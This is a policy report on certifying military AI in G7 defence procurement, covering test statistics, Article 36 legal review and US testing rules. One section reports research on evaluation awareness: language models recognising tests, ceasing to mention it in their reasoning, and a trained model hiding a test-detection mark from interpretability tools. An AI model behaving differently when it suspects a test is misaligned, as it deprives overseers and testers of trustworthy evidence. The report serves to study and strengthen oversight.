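# Requiring test certification of military AI in G7 defence procurement and modernisation contracts

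## What is TEVV certification, and how do armed forces buy AI?

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) determines whether a system meets its specification and does its job in use. Certification is a formal statement by a named body that a specific version of a system met defined criteria under defined conditions. Armed forces buy artificial intelligence as part of new weapons, as an upgrade to old ones, and as software that a supplier runs and updates on its own servers. Under a certification requirement, the supplier would have to obtain such a statement before the defence ministry accepts the product, pays for it or lets a unit use it.

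The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) is a useful group for studying such a requirement. Its members buy a great deal of defence equipment and are home to many of the firms that sell it. All but Japan belong to NATO, so their forces often need equipment that works together. However, the G7 itself awards no contracts and makes no law. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes procurement as a national matter, influenced to some extent by European Union rules, NATO requirements and export controls. In practice, a G7 certification requirement would be seven national requirements, with similar wording at best.

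### Testing a vehicle detector

Suppose an army wants software that picks out vehicles in drone video. A programmer could write the rules by hand, such as flagging any warm object of a certain size that moves along a road. In its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the United States Department of Defense, also called the Department of War, regards AI of that kind as "just software" that standard test methods can handle, and focuses on machine learning. In machine learning, the developer feeds a model many video frames in which people have marked the vehicles, and an automatic process adjusts the model whenever its output is wrong. Nobody writes the resulting procedure, which in computer vision may have hundreds of millions of numerical parameters.

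Testing the detector means running it and recording what happens. Testers might run it on two hundred hours of footage in which analysts have already marked every vehicle, and count the hits, misses and false alarms. Evaluation is the judgement of what those counts mean. The misses might cluster on trucks parked under trees, which would matter far more to a unit looking for hidden artillery than to one counting traffic on a motorway.

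Verification checks test results against the written specification. If the contract requires the software to detect nine trucks in ten, in daylight, from 1,500 metres, running on the drone's own computer, verification establishes whether it does. Validation establishes whether the software does the job the unit needs. A detector can pass verification and fail validation because the specification didn't cover dusk, when the unit does most of its flying, or because the operator gets so many false alarms that she stops looking.

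These definitions stay the same when part of a system is AI, as Pullum points out in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*. Engineers treat the AI as a subsystem and check it along with its interfaces, so here they check the camera, the radio link and the operator's screen as well as the model.

The Department of Defense says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, for five reasons: their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in input can alter those outputs, some models are complex and opaque, the number of parameters is very large, and the components' behaviour depends in complicated ways on the training data. Developers also change their systems quickly. Test teams therefore struggle to generalise from particular tests to the broader judgement needed for a purchase. For example, a detector that performs well over farmland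 in July may not perform well over snow.

This is why the definition of certification refers to defined conditions. A certificate for the detector would have to name the software version, the testing body, the pass marks and the operating conditions, meaning the environments, inputs and uses for which the supplier designed the system and the testers examined it. Official texts often call these conditions the "operational design domain". The certificate might cover version 4.1 with one particular camera, in daylight, without snow, between 1,000 and 2,000 metres.

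No standard TEVV certificate exists for buyers to request. The European Defence Agency, which supports defence cooperation among EU member states, reports that there are no universal certification standards for autonomous systems, that criteria differ by region, and that suppliers struggle to win approval in several jurisdictions. General standards for AI testing are also at an early stage. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, from the US standards institute NIST, is an outline on which the institute invites comments, and it leaves specific methods to an appendix partly because some of them are not mature. A ministry that wrote "the supplier shall provide a TEVV certificate" into a contract would also have to name the certifying body, the criteria and the conditions, because the clause alone would require almost nothing.

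### Certification, acceptance and permission to field

Certification is a testing body's finding about evidence, and it does not oblige anyone to buy the system. Acceptance is the buyer's formal decision that a delivery meets the contract, and it normally triggers payment. The ministry could rightly reject certified software if the contract for the vehicle detector also requires operator training, documentation and a working link to the ground station, none of which the testing body examined. If the contract contains no performance figure, the ministry may have to accept software that no testing body would certify.

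Permission to field is a further decision, by military or political authorities, that a unit may use the system. They must consider matters outside the supplier's contract, such as whether crews have trained on the system and whether the network it runs on is secure. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023 requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, as Goussac and Boulanin explain. A detector that only highlights vehicles for a human analyst might not need those officials' approval, but someone would still have to permit its use, and a certificate would be part of the evidence for that decision.

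### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions requires legal review of new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", breach the protocol or any other international law that applies to that state.

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom are parties to the protocol and owe this duty. The United States is the only G7 state that is not a party. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) reports that the United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has stated that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which would bind it even without a treaty.

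Some lawyers think the United States still has a legal duty to review military AI. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, derive one from Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. They argue that a state would fall short of that undertaking if it fielded an AI system without asking whether it could be used lawfully. Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires a review but thinks this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. It arises only before fielding and covers only humanitarian law, whereas Article 36 applies from the study stage and also covers human rights and environmental law.

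On Buchan's reading, the duty to review covers the vehicle detector if the army uses its output to help choose targets. The definition he adopts of a "means of warfare" is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. He concludes that this includes software that helps people find targets, even when humans take the final decision, but not software for mapping terrain or for navigation. By his account, the United States reviews only "weapons or weapons systems", so the detector could go unreviewed there unless it formed an integral part of a weapon.

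Unlike testing, a legal review under Article 36 requires no technical assessment of how efficient a weapon is, so a mediocre detector may be lawful. According to guidance from the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross), reviewers need only consider normal or expected use, since almost any weapon can be misused unlawfully, and the treaty does not specify how they should proceed. They do still need test results. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer could approve it with conditions on its use. Similarly, the operating conditions on the detector's certificate could become limits in the orders of the unit that flies it.

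A certificate could not replace the review, because the buying state has to conduct its own and may not rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another state's evaluation. The United Kingdom reviews equipment even when another country's forces already use it. Buchan cautions that when nobody can explain why a model performs well, its record of compliance in tests "may be more luck than judgement". Companies hold much of the information that reviewers need, including test information, and Goussac and Liivoja list trade secrets, liability, classification and a shortage of technical expertise among the things that can keep reviewers from getting it. That is a reason to settle access to test data in the contract, before the ministry loses its bargaining power.

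### Where a certificate could enter the procurement cycle

Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical purchase into six phases. The ministry assesses what its forces need, specifies the technical requirements, explores the market and invites tenders, evaluates the bids and selects one after negotiation, manages the contract and delivery, and reviews the result. With software and AI, these phases often overlap and repeat.

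During the first two phases the ministry has not chosen a product, so there is nothing to certify. But for a later certificate to be useful, the specification must set requirements that a tester can check, such as detecting nine trucks in ten from 1,500 metres in daylight, rather than "reliable detection of vehicles". Goussac and Boulanin argue that requirements should be explicit, testable and fit for a contract before the ministry invites tenders, because they may be hard to add afterwards. After that, a ministry could demand a certificate at six points.

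| Moment | Phase | What the ministry could require for the vehicle detector | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding | Solicitation of tenders | Each bidder submits a certificate with its offer | Excludes products still in development; the certified conditions may not match the army's |
| Award | Evaluation, negotiation and selection | A testing body runs the leading bids on footage that no bidder has seen | Somebody must pay to test the losing bids |
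| Acceptance | Contract and delivery management | The delivered version has a certificate, or the ministry may reject it | Officials under pressure to deliver may waive the condition |
| Payment | Contract and delivery management | The ministry holds back part of the price until the certificate arrives | Small suppliers may run short of cash |
| Fielding | After delivery; not a separate phase | No unit uses the detector outside the certified conditions | The supplier already has its money |
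| Renewal | Review | The supplier has the current version tested again before an extension | The certificate may be out of date long before the renewal falls due |

For most purchases, acceptance and payment look like the best stages at which to require a certificate, because the evidence then covers the version the army will receive and the ministry still has leverage over the supplier. Requiring a certificate at the bidding stage suits finished products. Testing at contract award needs a facility where officials can compare rival models on equal terms. The British Ministry of Defence launched a pilot of such a facility, the AI Model Arena, in November 2025 to evaluate models against its own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security.

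The sequence in the table suits a system delivered once, but since 2024 British procurement policy has favoured "spiral development", in which the ministry fields a minimum version quickly and improves it in service. The ministry then accepts the system many times, and somebody has to decide which later versions need a new certificate.

### New purchases, modernisation contracts and subscriptions

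Goussac and Boulanin observe that a ministry may acquire AI as part of a new platform, as an upgrade to an existing system, or as software for use across several systems. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the United States Air Force, calls the first two "baked-in" and "bolted on".

If the army buys a new drone with the detector already inside, one main contractor can be responsible for the aircraft, the camera and the software, and testers can examine them together. A modernisation contract, which upgrades equipment already in service, is more difficult. The army's existing drones may have an older camera with a coarser picture, in which case a certificate for the detector with the newer camera proves little. One firm may have built the aircraft and another the software, each with a reason to blame the other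 for a failure. Testers also have to check that the addition has not broken functions that worked before. The National Academies expect old equipment, upgraded equipment and new AI systems to operate side by side, so errors in one system can cascade into others through weapons, command systems and networks, a risk that a certificate for the detector alone would not cover.

With AI as a service, the army subscribes to a detector that the supplier provides, usually through a cloud platform, and keeps updating. Goussac and Boulanin point out that this undercuts traditional procurement's assumptions that the buyer receives a finished product and that there is a settled model to test and certify. The ministry might accept the service in March because it has a good certificate. In June the supplier might retrain the model on desert footage to please another customer, making the detector worse at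 finding trucks in European woodland. Because the update involves no new delivery, no acceptance procedure starts unless the contract provides for one.

A contract can deal with this by requiring requalification, in which testers repeat some or all of the tests, after any material change. The contract would define a material change as one to the model, its data or its use that is large enough to put earlier test results in doubt. Lawyers face the same difficulty with Article 36, which applies only to "new" weapons, means and methods. Buchan holds that a material change makes an existing system new. On this view, software that passively defends a state's own networks needs another review if developers modify it to pursue an enemy on the enemy's networks, but a drone made lighter to burn less fuel does not. Australia's published guidance on autonomous weapons instead spreads review over the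 whole life of the system. Under Buchan's test, an update that taught the vehicle detector to find people would clearly need a new review. It is much harder to say whether routine retraining needs one when it keeps the detector's purpose but changes which trucks it misses, and most updates delivered under a subscription are of this kind.

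## What can a test certificate truthfully say about an AI system?

To be truthful, a certificate must name the version, the tester, the pass marks and the operating conditions. It must also describe the test data, give the statistical confidence behind the result and state its own expiry date. If any of these seven entries is missing, the ministry can misread the certificate or the supplier can claim more than it supports. The entries for the vehicle detector might look like this, with invented figures.

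| Entry | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Detector 4.1, with a checksum of the model file, on the drone's own computer | The supplier ships 4.2, or compresses the model to fit a smaller computer |
| Operating conditions | Daylight, no snow, 1,000 to 2,000 metres, one named camera, a trained analyst at the screen | The unit flies at dusk and assumes the result still holds |
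| Measures and thresholds | Finds at least 90% of trucks; at most two false alarms per flight hour | The supplier reports whichever measure looks best |
| Test data | 46 passes over trucks, each on a different flight, on footage the supplier never saw | The supplier tunes the detector to the test |
| Confidence level | 95% | A short lucky run looks the same as a long convincing one |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or the first material change | The certificate outlives the model it describes |
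| Tester | A named laboratory, who paid it, and whether it had access to the model itself | A supplier's own test passes for an independent one |

The choice of measure matters as much as the pass mark. Recall is the share of real trucks that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that really are trucks. Precision depends on how common trucks are. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of empty frames. If half the test frames contain a truck, about 99 alerts in 100 are genuine. On a patrol where one frame in a thousand contains a truck, only about one alert in twelve is genuine. Both figures are correct, so a certificate that gives precision also has to give the share of test frames that contained a truck.

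The United States Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 on operational testing of AI-enabled systems (DoD, 2024) has a useful rule for test data. Testers must keep an independent test set that shares no items with the developer's data and that the developer never sees. It should contain both familiar inputs and inputs unlike the training data, and it should grow over time. The manual also calls for a "model card", which describes a model's capabilities and limits, and a "data card", which describes where the data came from and how people labelled it. A ministry could attach both cards to the certificate.

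### How many trials does a claim need?

Suppose that the detector succeeds in a share p of all trials, and that each trial's outcome is independent of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is then p^n. Testers want a run so long that a detector with a success rate below p would produce it at most 5% of the time, so they need p^n ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For a 90% success rate, ln(0.05) is about −2.996 and ln(0.90) is about −0.105. Dividing the first by the second gives 28.4, so testers need 29 trials without a failure. The same calculation gives 299 trials for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%. The documentation for the Python library "reliability" also reaches 2,995 in its worked example, and warns that if any trial fails, the testers have not shown the target rate.

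"95% confidence" means that the test procedure would pass a substandard detector at most one time in twenty, not that the detector has a 95% chance of being good enough. The certificate should therefore state the confidence level. Schenkelberg (2015), a reliability engineer, considers a supplier that tests 22 samples without a failure. The supplier can claim a 90% success rate with 90% confidence, but only 87% with 95% confidence.

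A test that allows no failures is hard for suppliers to pass. A detector that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true success rate of about 99.96%. Testers can allow for some failures if they run more trials. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed to show a 90% success rate from 29 to 46, and a 99% success rate from 299 to 473. Testers must fix the number of trials in advance, because a supplier that keeps testing until the figures look good can eventually pass with a bad product.

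More trials are needed when the ministry wants a separate result for each set of conditions. Three light levels (day, dusk and night), two kinds of terrain, and snow or no snow make twelve combinations. Certifying each at 99% takes 12 × 299 = 3,588 trials without a failure. The army could instead spread 299 trials over all twelve, but that would support a claim only about the average success rate over that mix. Each combination would get about 25 trials, enough to show a success rate of 89%.

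Even 3,588 trials are not enough if the ministry issues a separate certificate for each of the twelve combinations, because the supplier has twelve chances to pass by luck. If the detector were just below 99% in every combination, it would have a 46% chance of passing at least one test. Holding that risk to 5% would take 546 trials per combination, or 6,552 in all. A single certificate that requires the detector to pass all twelve tests avoids the extra trials, because any combination that falls short would still have to pass its own test.

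The arithmetic fails if the trials are not independent. If the 300 trials are video frames from ten clips, 30 frames each, a detector that finds a truck in one frame will probably find it in the next. In the extreme case, where the detector either succeeds on every frame in a clip or fails on every frame, the army has ten trials rather than 300, and can claim 74% rather than 99%.

A certificate that gives only the number of trials can make the evidence look far stronger than it is. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) reports 11,480 trials of six AI models on laboratory and household tasks, but there were only eleven different tasks, and repeated runs of a task differed only in the randomness of the model's output. Alt therefore treated the task as the unit of evidence and calculated the uncertainty from the eleven tasks.

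The trials must also resemble real use, because the formula applies only to the kinds of situations that testers sampled. In every task, Alt paired a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene, such as an order to put samples in a fridge when one was a *Salmonella* culture. When he asked the models in a chat what a robot should do, they chose the hazardous action in 14% of trials. When the same models controlled a simulated robot arm, the rate was 47%, and one model's rate rose from 2% to 80%. The overall rise came entirely from the three models with public weights; the three closed models showed no measurable increase. More chat trials would not have corrected the estimate for the robot. The operating conditions therefore include the interface through which a model receives its inputs and acts.

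The accuracy of the testers' scoring also limits what a certificate can claim. Alt used another AI model to grade written answers, checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, and agreed with all 33 of the "safe" verdicts among them. By the formula, 33 out of 33 shows that the grader's "safe" verdicts are right at least 91% of the time. That is a good result for research but too weak to support a certificate that claims 99%.

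### Why real use departs from the test

The detector's inputs can drift away from those in the certificate after the test, as when the army moves to another region, the enemy buys different trucks, or a new camera produces slightly different colours. DoD requires testers to enable the "timely detection of data drift" and wants programmes to plan how they will monitor a system after fielding. Systems that keep learning in service are a bigger problem, because they are no longer the systems the testers examined.

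An adversary makes the problem harder because he picks the inputs. If the detector fails on one scene in a thousand, random trials will show a success rate of about 99.9%. An enemy who discovers that a certain pattern of netting causes the failure will put it on every truck, and the success rate against him may fall close to zero. Random sampling can't measure that drop. DoD's manual calls for live-fire testing to include data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), evasion (inputs designed to fool it), and attempts to interrogate the model and extract information from it. A certificate can truthfully report who attacked the system, for how long, with what access and what they found, but it can't give the probability of an attack that nobody has thought of.

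Failures are also hard to interpret. When ordinary software fails, an engineer can often find the faulty line and work out which other cases it affects. If the detector misses a truck beside a haystack, nobody may be able to tell whether the haystack, the shadow or the angle caused the miss, or how many other scenes would cause the same failure. Training is also partly random, and DoD warns that the same training inputs can produce different models on different runs. A certificate for one trained model is therefore weak evidence about a second model trained the same way.

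An operator may stop looking after too many false alarms, or may trust the detector too much and never look for the trucks it misses. In either case, the analyst and detector together perform differently from the detector alone. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, argue that testing has to involve human users throughout a system's life. DoD likewise wants testers to examine whether users can predict what a system will do, including outside its expected limits, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Such testing is expensive because each trial needs a trained analyst who has not seen the footage before.

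General-purpose models are the hardest to certify because they have no single task on which to count successes. The same large language model might summarise intelligence reports one day and draft a supply plan the next. DoD's manual excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. *DIA releases AI TEVV RFI* (Intelligence Community News, 2026) reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency asked industry in January 2026 for help with standardised, measurable TEVV metrics. For now, the honest course is to certify a model for one bounded use, such as summarising English-language reports of up to twenty pages for an analyst who has the originals.

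### Models that recognise tests

All this assumes that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. Some language models can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The vehicle detector doesn't raise this problem, but the models that armies use for analysis and planning may.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. Li and colleagues regard these figures as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked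 is unlikely to do so without being asked.

A model's written reasoning appears to be becoming a less reliable sign of whether it has noticed a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites findings by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but the rate at which the models mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives identification rates of 72% and 80% from the UK institute's testing. Both papers rely on Anthropic's own documentation and report a rise in identification, but its size is unsettled.

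Looking inside the model is not yet a dependable alternative. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found an internal signal in each of six models with public weights that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. At least 93.9% of the models' answers showed no sign of this distinction. But judging a single case is harder than separating two large groups of prompts, and Donnelly and colleagues tried this. They trained a model to put a "§" in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading a model's internal state, giving them no information about what the mark meant. None could reliably predict when it would appear.

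It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests under different framings. On average the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. The lower rate under grading is therefore weak evidence that models behave better for an examiner, and only 21 of the 140 measured effects were statistically significant. Some of the recognition was also shallow, since several models that had seemed good at spotting tests did no better than chance when a prompt's format was separated from its purpose.

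There is evidence that careful testers can make it harder for models to recognise a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulated research-assistant tasks that the four models they tested could not reliably tell from real use. Alt found that models often suspected a test when the hazard came immediately, so he placed one or two routine jobs before it. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that its tests of Claude 4.6 could not offer reliable evidence about the model's alignment.

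If a model's behaviour depends on cues that exist only in tests, the trials don't resemble real use, and 2,995 clean results are little better evidence than 29. For certification, this holds whether or not the model "means" to mislead anyone. Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how recognisable a test was as a test, alongside its results. That would be a sensible eighth entry on a language model's certificate.

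### Which of the INHR practices could become contract criteria?

Military testers have some shared guidance on these problems. In December 2024, INHR published a white paper with 22 practices for testing military AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary by the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on the practices after nearly two years of unofficial talks. The white paper binds no government, but G7 suppliers will find it hard to dismiss a practice as eccentric if experts from rival powers have agreed on it.

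The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, labels the practices A to V. Practices A to O cover the system and its test plan. They contain almost no numbers, so a contracting officer would have to supply those. The criteria below illustrate how that might look.

| Practice | What it asks for | A possible contract criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A | Test data close to deployment conditions, with records of origin and quality | Every clip comes from the army's own drones or carries a "synthetic" label |
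| E | Tests of edge cases and failsafe modes | When the video link drops, the screen shows a warning within two seconds in 29 trials out of 29 |
| F | A plan for when simulation counts and how testers validate it | Simulated trials count only if recall on simulated and real footage differs by three points or less |
| H | Operators able to supervise the system in operational conditions | Analysts on a full shift reject at least 80% of planted false alerts |
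| I | Stated and tested limits on the errors of generative AI | A report summariser invents no unit location in 299 reports |
| K | Tests of the whole system, including older platforms | The detector passes on the drone and ground station, not only on the supplier's server |
| M | "Red teams" that look for catastrophic errors | An independent team attacks for ten days, and the supplier fixes or documents each finding |
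| N | Checks that the fielded system still meets its goals | The supplier must act if monthly recall on sampled footage falls below 85% |

Practices G, J, L and O would work as documents the supplier must deliver: a plan for reporting results, test data that the legal reviewers can use, a hazard analysis before use in a new setting, and records of data management. It is much easier for an official to check that these documents exist than to judge their quality. Practice D, on retesting before each redeployment, depends on what counts as a material change. Practices B and C, on choosing methods and building in test requirements from the start, are largely for the ministry to follow before it has a supplier.

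Practices P to V are mostly addressed to governments and cover matters such as the role of the United Nations, dialogue between states and the precautionary principle. They wouldn't work as criteria for a vehicle detector. The exception is practice S, on investigating serious incidents, which a contract could support by requiring the supplier to keep logs and hand them over after an accident.

### Certificate or assurance case?

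Unlike a pass/fail certificate, which reduces the evidence to one answer, an assurance case sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence for each step, so a reviewer can challenge any step. For the detector, the claim might be that analysts using version 4.1 will find nine trucks in ten on summer daylight patrols. The argument would have four steps, each with its own evidence: the detector finds nine in ten in tests (the 46 flights), the test footage resembles the patrols (a comparison of the two), analysts act on the alerts (trials with analysts), and the drones carry the version the laboratory examined (the checksum).

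The main advantage of a certificate is that anyone can tell whether a supplier has one. Officials can use it to compare bidders, set conditions for payment and defend their decision in court. The ministry also needs fewer experts because the testing body does the difficult part of the assessment. But with a single pass mark, a system that narrowly fails gets the same result as one that fails badly, and suppliers have a reason to tune their products to the test. The result also leaves out the assumptions behind the number of trials.

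An assurance case states those assumptions explicitly. It can include evidence that cannot be expressed as a success rate, such as the red team's report or an argument that a language model probably did not recognise the test. After an update, reviewers can see which steps in the case need new evidence. DoD's manual partly follows this approach by requiring testers to define the space in which a system will operate, collect evidence, and develop a rationale for its performance across that space.

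The supplier usually writes the case and has an incentive to make it persuasive. A weak step can be hard to find in a long document, two competent reviewers may disagree about it, and contracting officers have no natural pass mark for deciding when to pay. A ministry without its own specialists could end up approving whatever it receives, which would be worse than using a crude test that some products fail.

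For the vehicle detector, a certificate with all seven entries is probably enough, because the task is fixed and the army can run 29 or even 299 test flights. It is not enough for a general-purpose model, because it is hard to know whether the trials represent the use at all. For such a model, the ministry should ask for an assurance case and have an independent reviewer try to refute it. The certificate would then record that the reviewer accepted the case for one version and one use, and the contract could make payment depend on the reviewer's signature.

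## What testing do United States rules require before an AI system is bought or fielded?

Most American rules on testing military AI are instructions from the Department of Defense to its own staff, and they apply to suppliers only when an official writes them into a contract. Acts of Congress rank above these instructions, and officials cannot waive an act unless it lets them. Guidebooks and strategies rank below the instructions and are mostly advice. A certificate requirement would be harder to remove from an act than from an instruction, because a Secretary of Defense can withdraw an instruction alone, while changing an act requires Congress to pass another.

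### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The most demanding rule for AI in weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or systems that are not weapons.

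How much of the directive applies to the vehicle detector depends on what the army connects it to. If the detector highlights trucks for an analyst and the drone is unarmed, none of it applies. If an operator picks one of those trucks and sends a guided missile at it, the missile is a semi-autonomous weapon, and the army must meet the testing duties but doesn't need the senior approvals. If the missile picks the truck itself, the army normally needs the approvals as well.

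Each weapon must go through rigorous verification and validation of its hardware and software, followed by realistic testing. Officials need "sufficient confidence" that it works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that failures are unlikely and limited in their effects. They also need confidence that it completes an attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, stops or asks the operator.

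These policy paragraphs contain no success rate, number of trials or confidence level. The directive makes senior officials responsible for overseeing the standards and metrics, and requires the military departments to carry out the tests whatever contract route they use. The departments must also test changes made after the first operational test and certify that operators have had the right training. The standard for the weapon itself is "sufficient confidence", which is closer to assurance than to certification.

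Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The first approval can hold up a development contract, so it is the nearest thing in the directive to a condition of award, but there is usually no finished system to test at that point.

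An approved weapon needs approval again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. This trigger is narrower than the material change defined earlier. For example, retraining the detector so that it misses different trucks might well put old test results in doubt without taking the weapon outside its approval.

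The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior approval, including semi-autonomous weapons. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack are exempt if they engage objects rather than people. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt. Officials must record why an exemption applies, before development and again before fielding.

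The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most parts of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) counts this waiver among the loopholes kept from the 2012 version of the policy. A department spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense took this to mean that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. The policy's first seven years therefore offer no example of how strict the reviewers are.

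The 2023 text may not last much longer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update it and called for a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Secretary met the deadline.

### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing happens while engineers are still changing a system, to find faults and check progress against the specification. In operational testing, ordinary users try the system in realistic conditions. The department has a document on AI for each stage. The 2025 guidebook on developmental testing is advice, which a programme manager may decline to follow. Manual 5000.101, on operational testing, sets requirements for the department's testers, such as the independent test set, but these bind a supplier only if the contract repeats them.

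The manual excludes generative AI, so the department's most detailed requirements for testing AI do not cover a language model that drafts supply plans for a headquarters.

A long-standing federal statute, which officials can't override by memorandum, also bars the largest weapon programmes from going beyond low-rate initial production (the first small batches) until they have completed initial operational testing. This comes closer than any fielding rule to making a test result a condition of buying, because the large production orders can't be placed before then. Under Directive 3000.09, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose staff the Secretary cut sharply in 2025, approves operational test plans for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in major programmes and in others chosen for oversight. A detector bought as a modest software subscription would probably not fall under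 either rule.

### The responsible AI plan of 2022

In June 2022 the department published its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, a plan for applying its ethical principles for AI. The department promised standard contract language in the plan, but it is unclear whether it ever issued any. Any such language would bind a supplier only if a contracting officer put it in the contract or the department wrote it into its procurement regulation.

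The plan has the most force for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with it and with the ethical principles. Under one of those principles, an AI capability should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within them for as long as it is in service. A certificate's operating conditions serve a similar purpose.

Elsewhere the policy depends on officials' willingness to follow it, and the evidence on compliance is mixed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a report of 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets of responsible AI that the department set out in a 2021 memo. But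 four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Ten projects out of 300 can't be used to estimate a percentage for the whole department, and some of the ten were at an early stage. GAO's staffing figures are firmer evidence. The department authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told reporters that the tenets come from a memo, "so it's not a department instruction".

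### What changed in January 2026

Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, calls for an "AI-first" force and treats delay as the main danger. It directs the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to work with suppliers so that their latest models reach military users within 30 days of public release. It also makes a supplier's ability to meet that deadline a primary criterion for buying models.

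A team can do some useful testing in 30 days. For example, it could check 299 report summaries at about ten a day, enough to show a 99% success rate if none fails. It could not repeat that for dozens of uses, and the next model may arrive before the work is finished. The memorandum's deadline applies only to models already on public release, so it would not cover a purpose-built detector. Manual 5000.101 leaves out the general-purpose models that the deadline does cover.

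The memorandum also set up a body to remove barriers to fielding AI, with power to waive requirements not set by statute. The listed barriers include testing and certification, security approvals, data sharing and contracting. On its face, this power extends to Manual 5000.101 and even to Directive 3000.09, whose own waiver requires an urgent military need. It is unclear how far officials would use the power for a weapon. The body cannot waive the statute on operational testing or the testing provisions that Congress passed in December 2025.

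NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June, calls for both faster adoption of AI and standardised testing. It ordered the Secretary and the heads of the intelligence agencies to update their procurement processes within 120 days, by 3 October 2026, so that the newest models from several vendors come into use quickly. By the same date, the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standardised TEVV methodologies for national security AI, including methods for "conformity verification", or checking that a system meets a standard. These went to White House officials for review before any publication, and some may stay classified, which would make it hard for suppliers to test against them.

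The same memorandum requires agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help with detectors bought by subscription, but officials could still approve an update without asking for a new test. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. Nobody outside the government can enforce these requirements in court.

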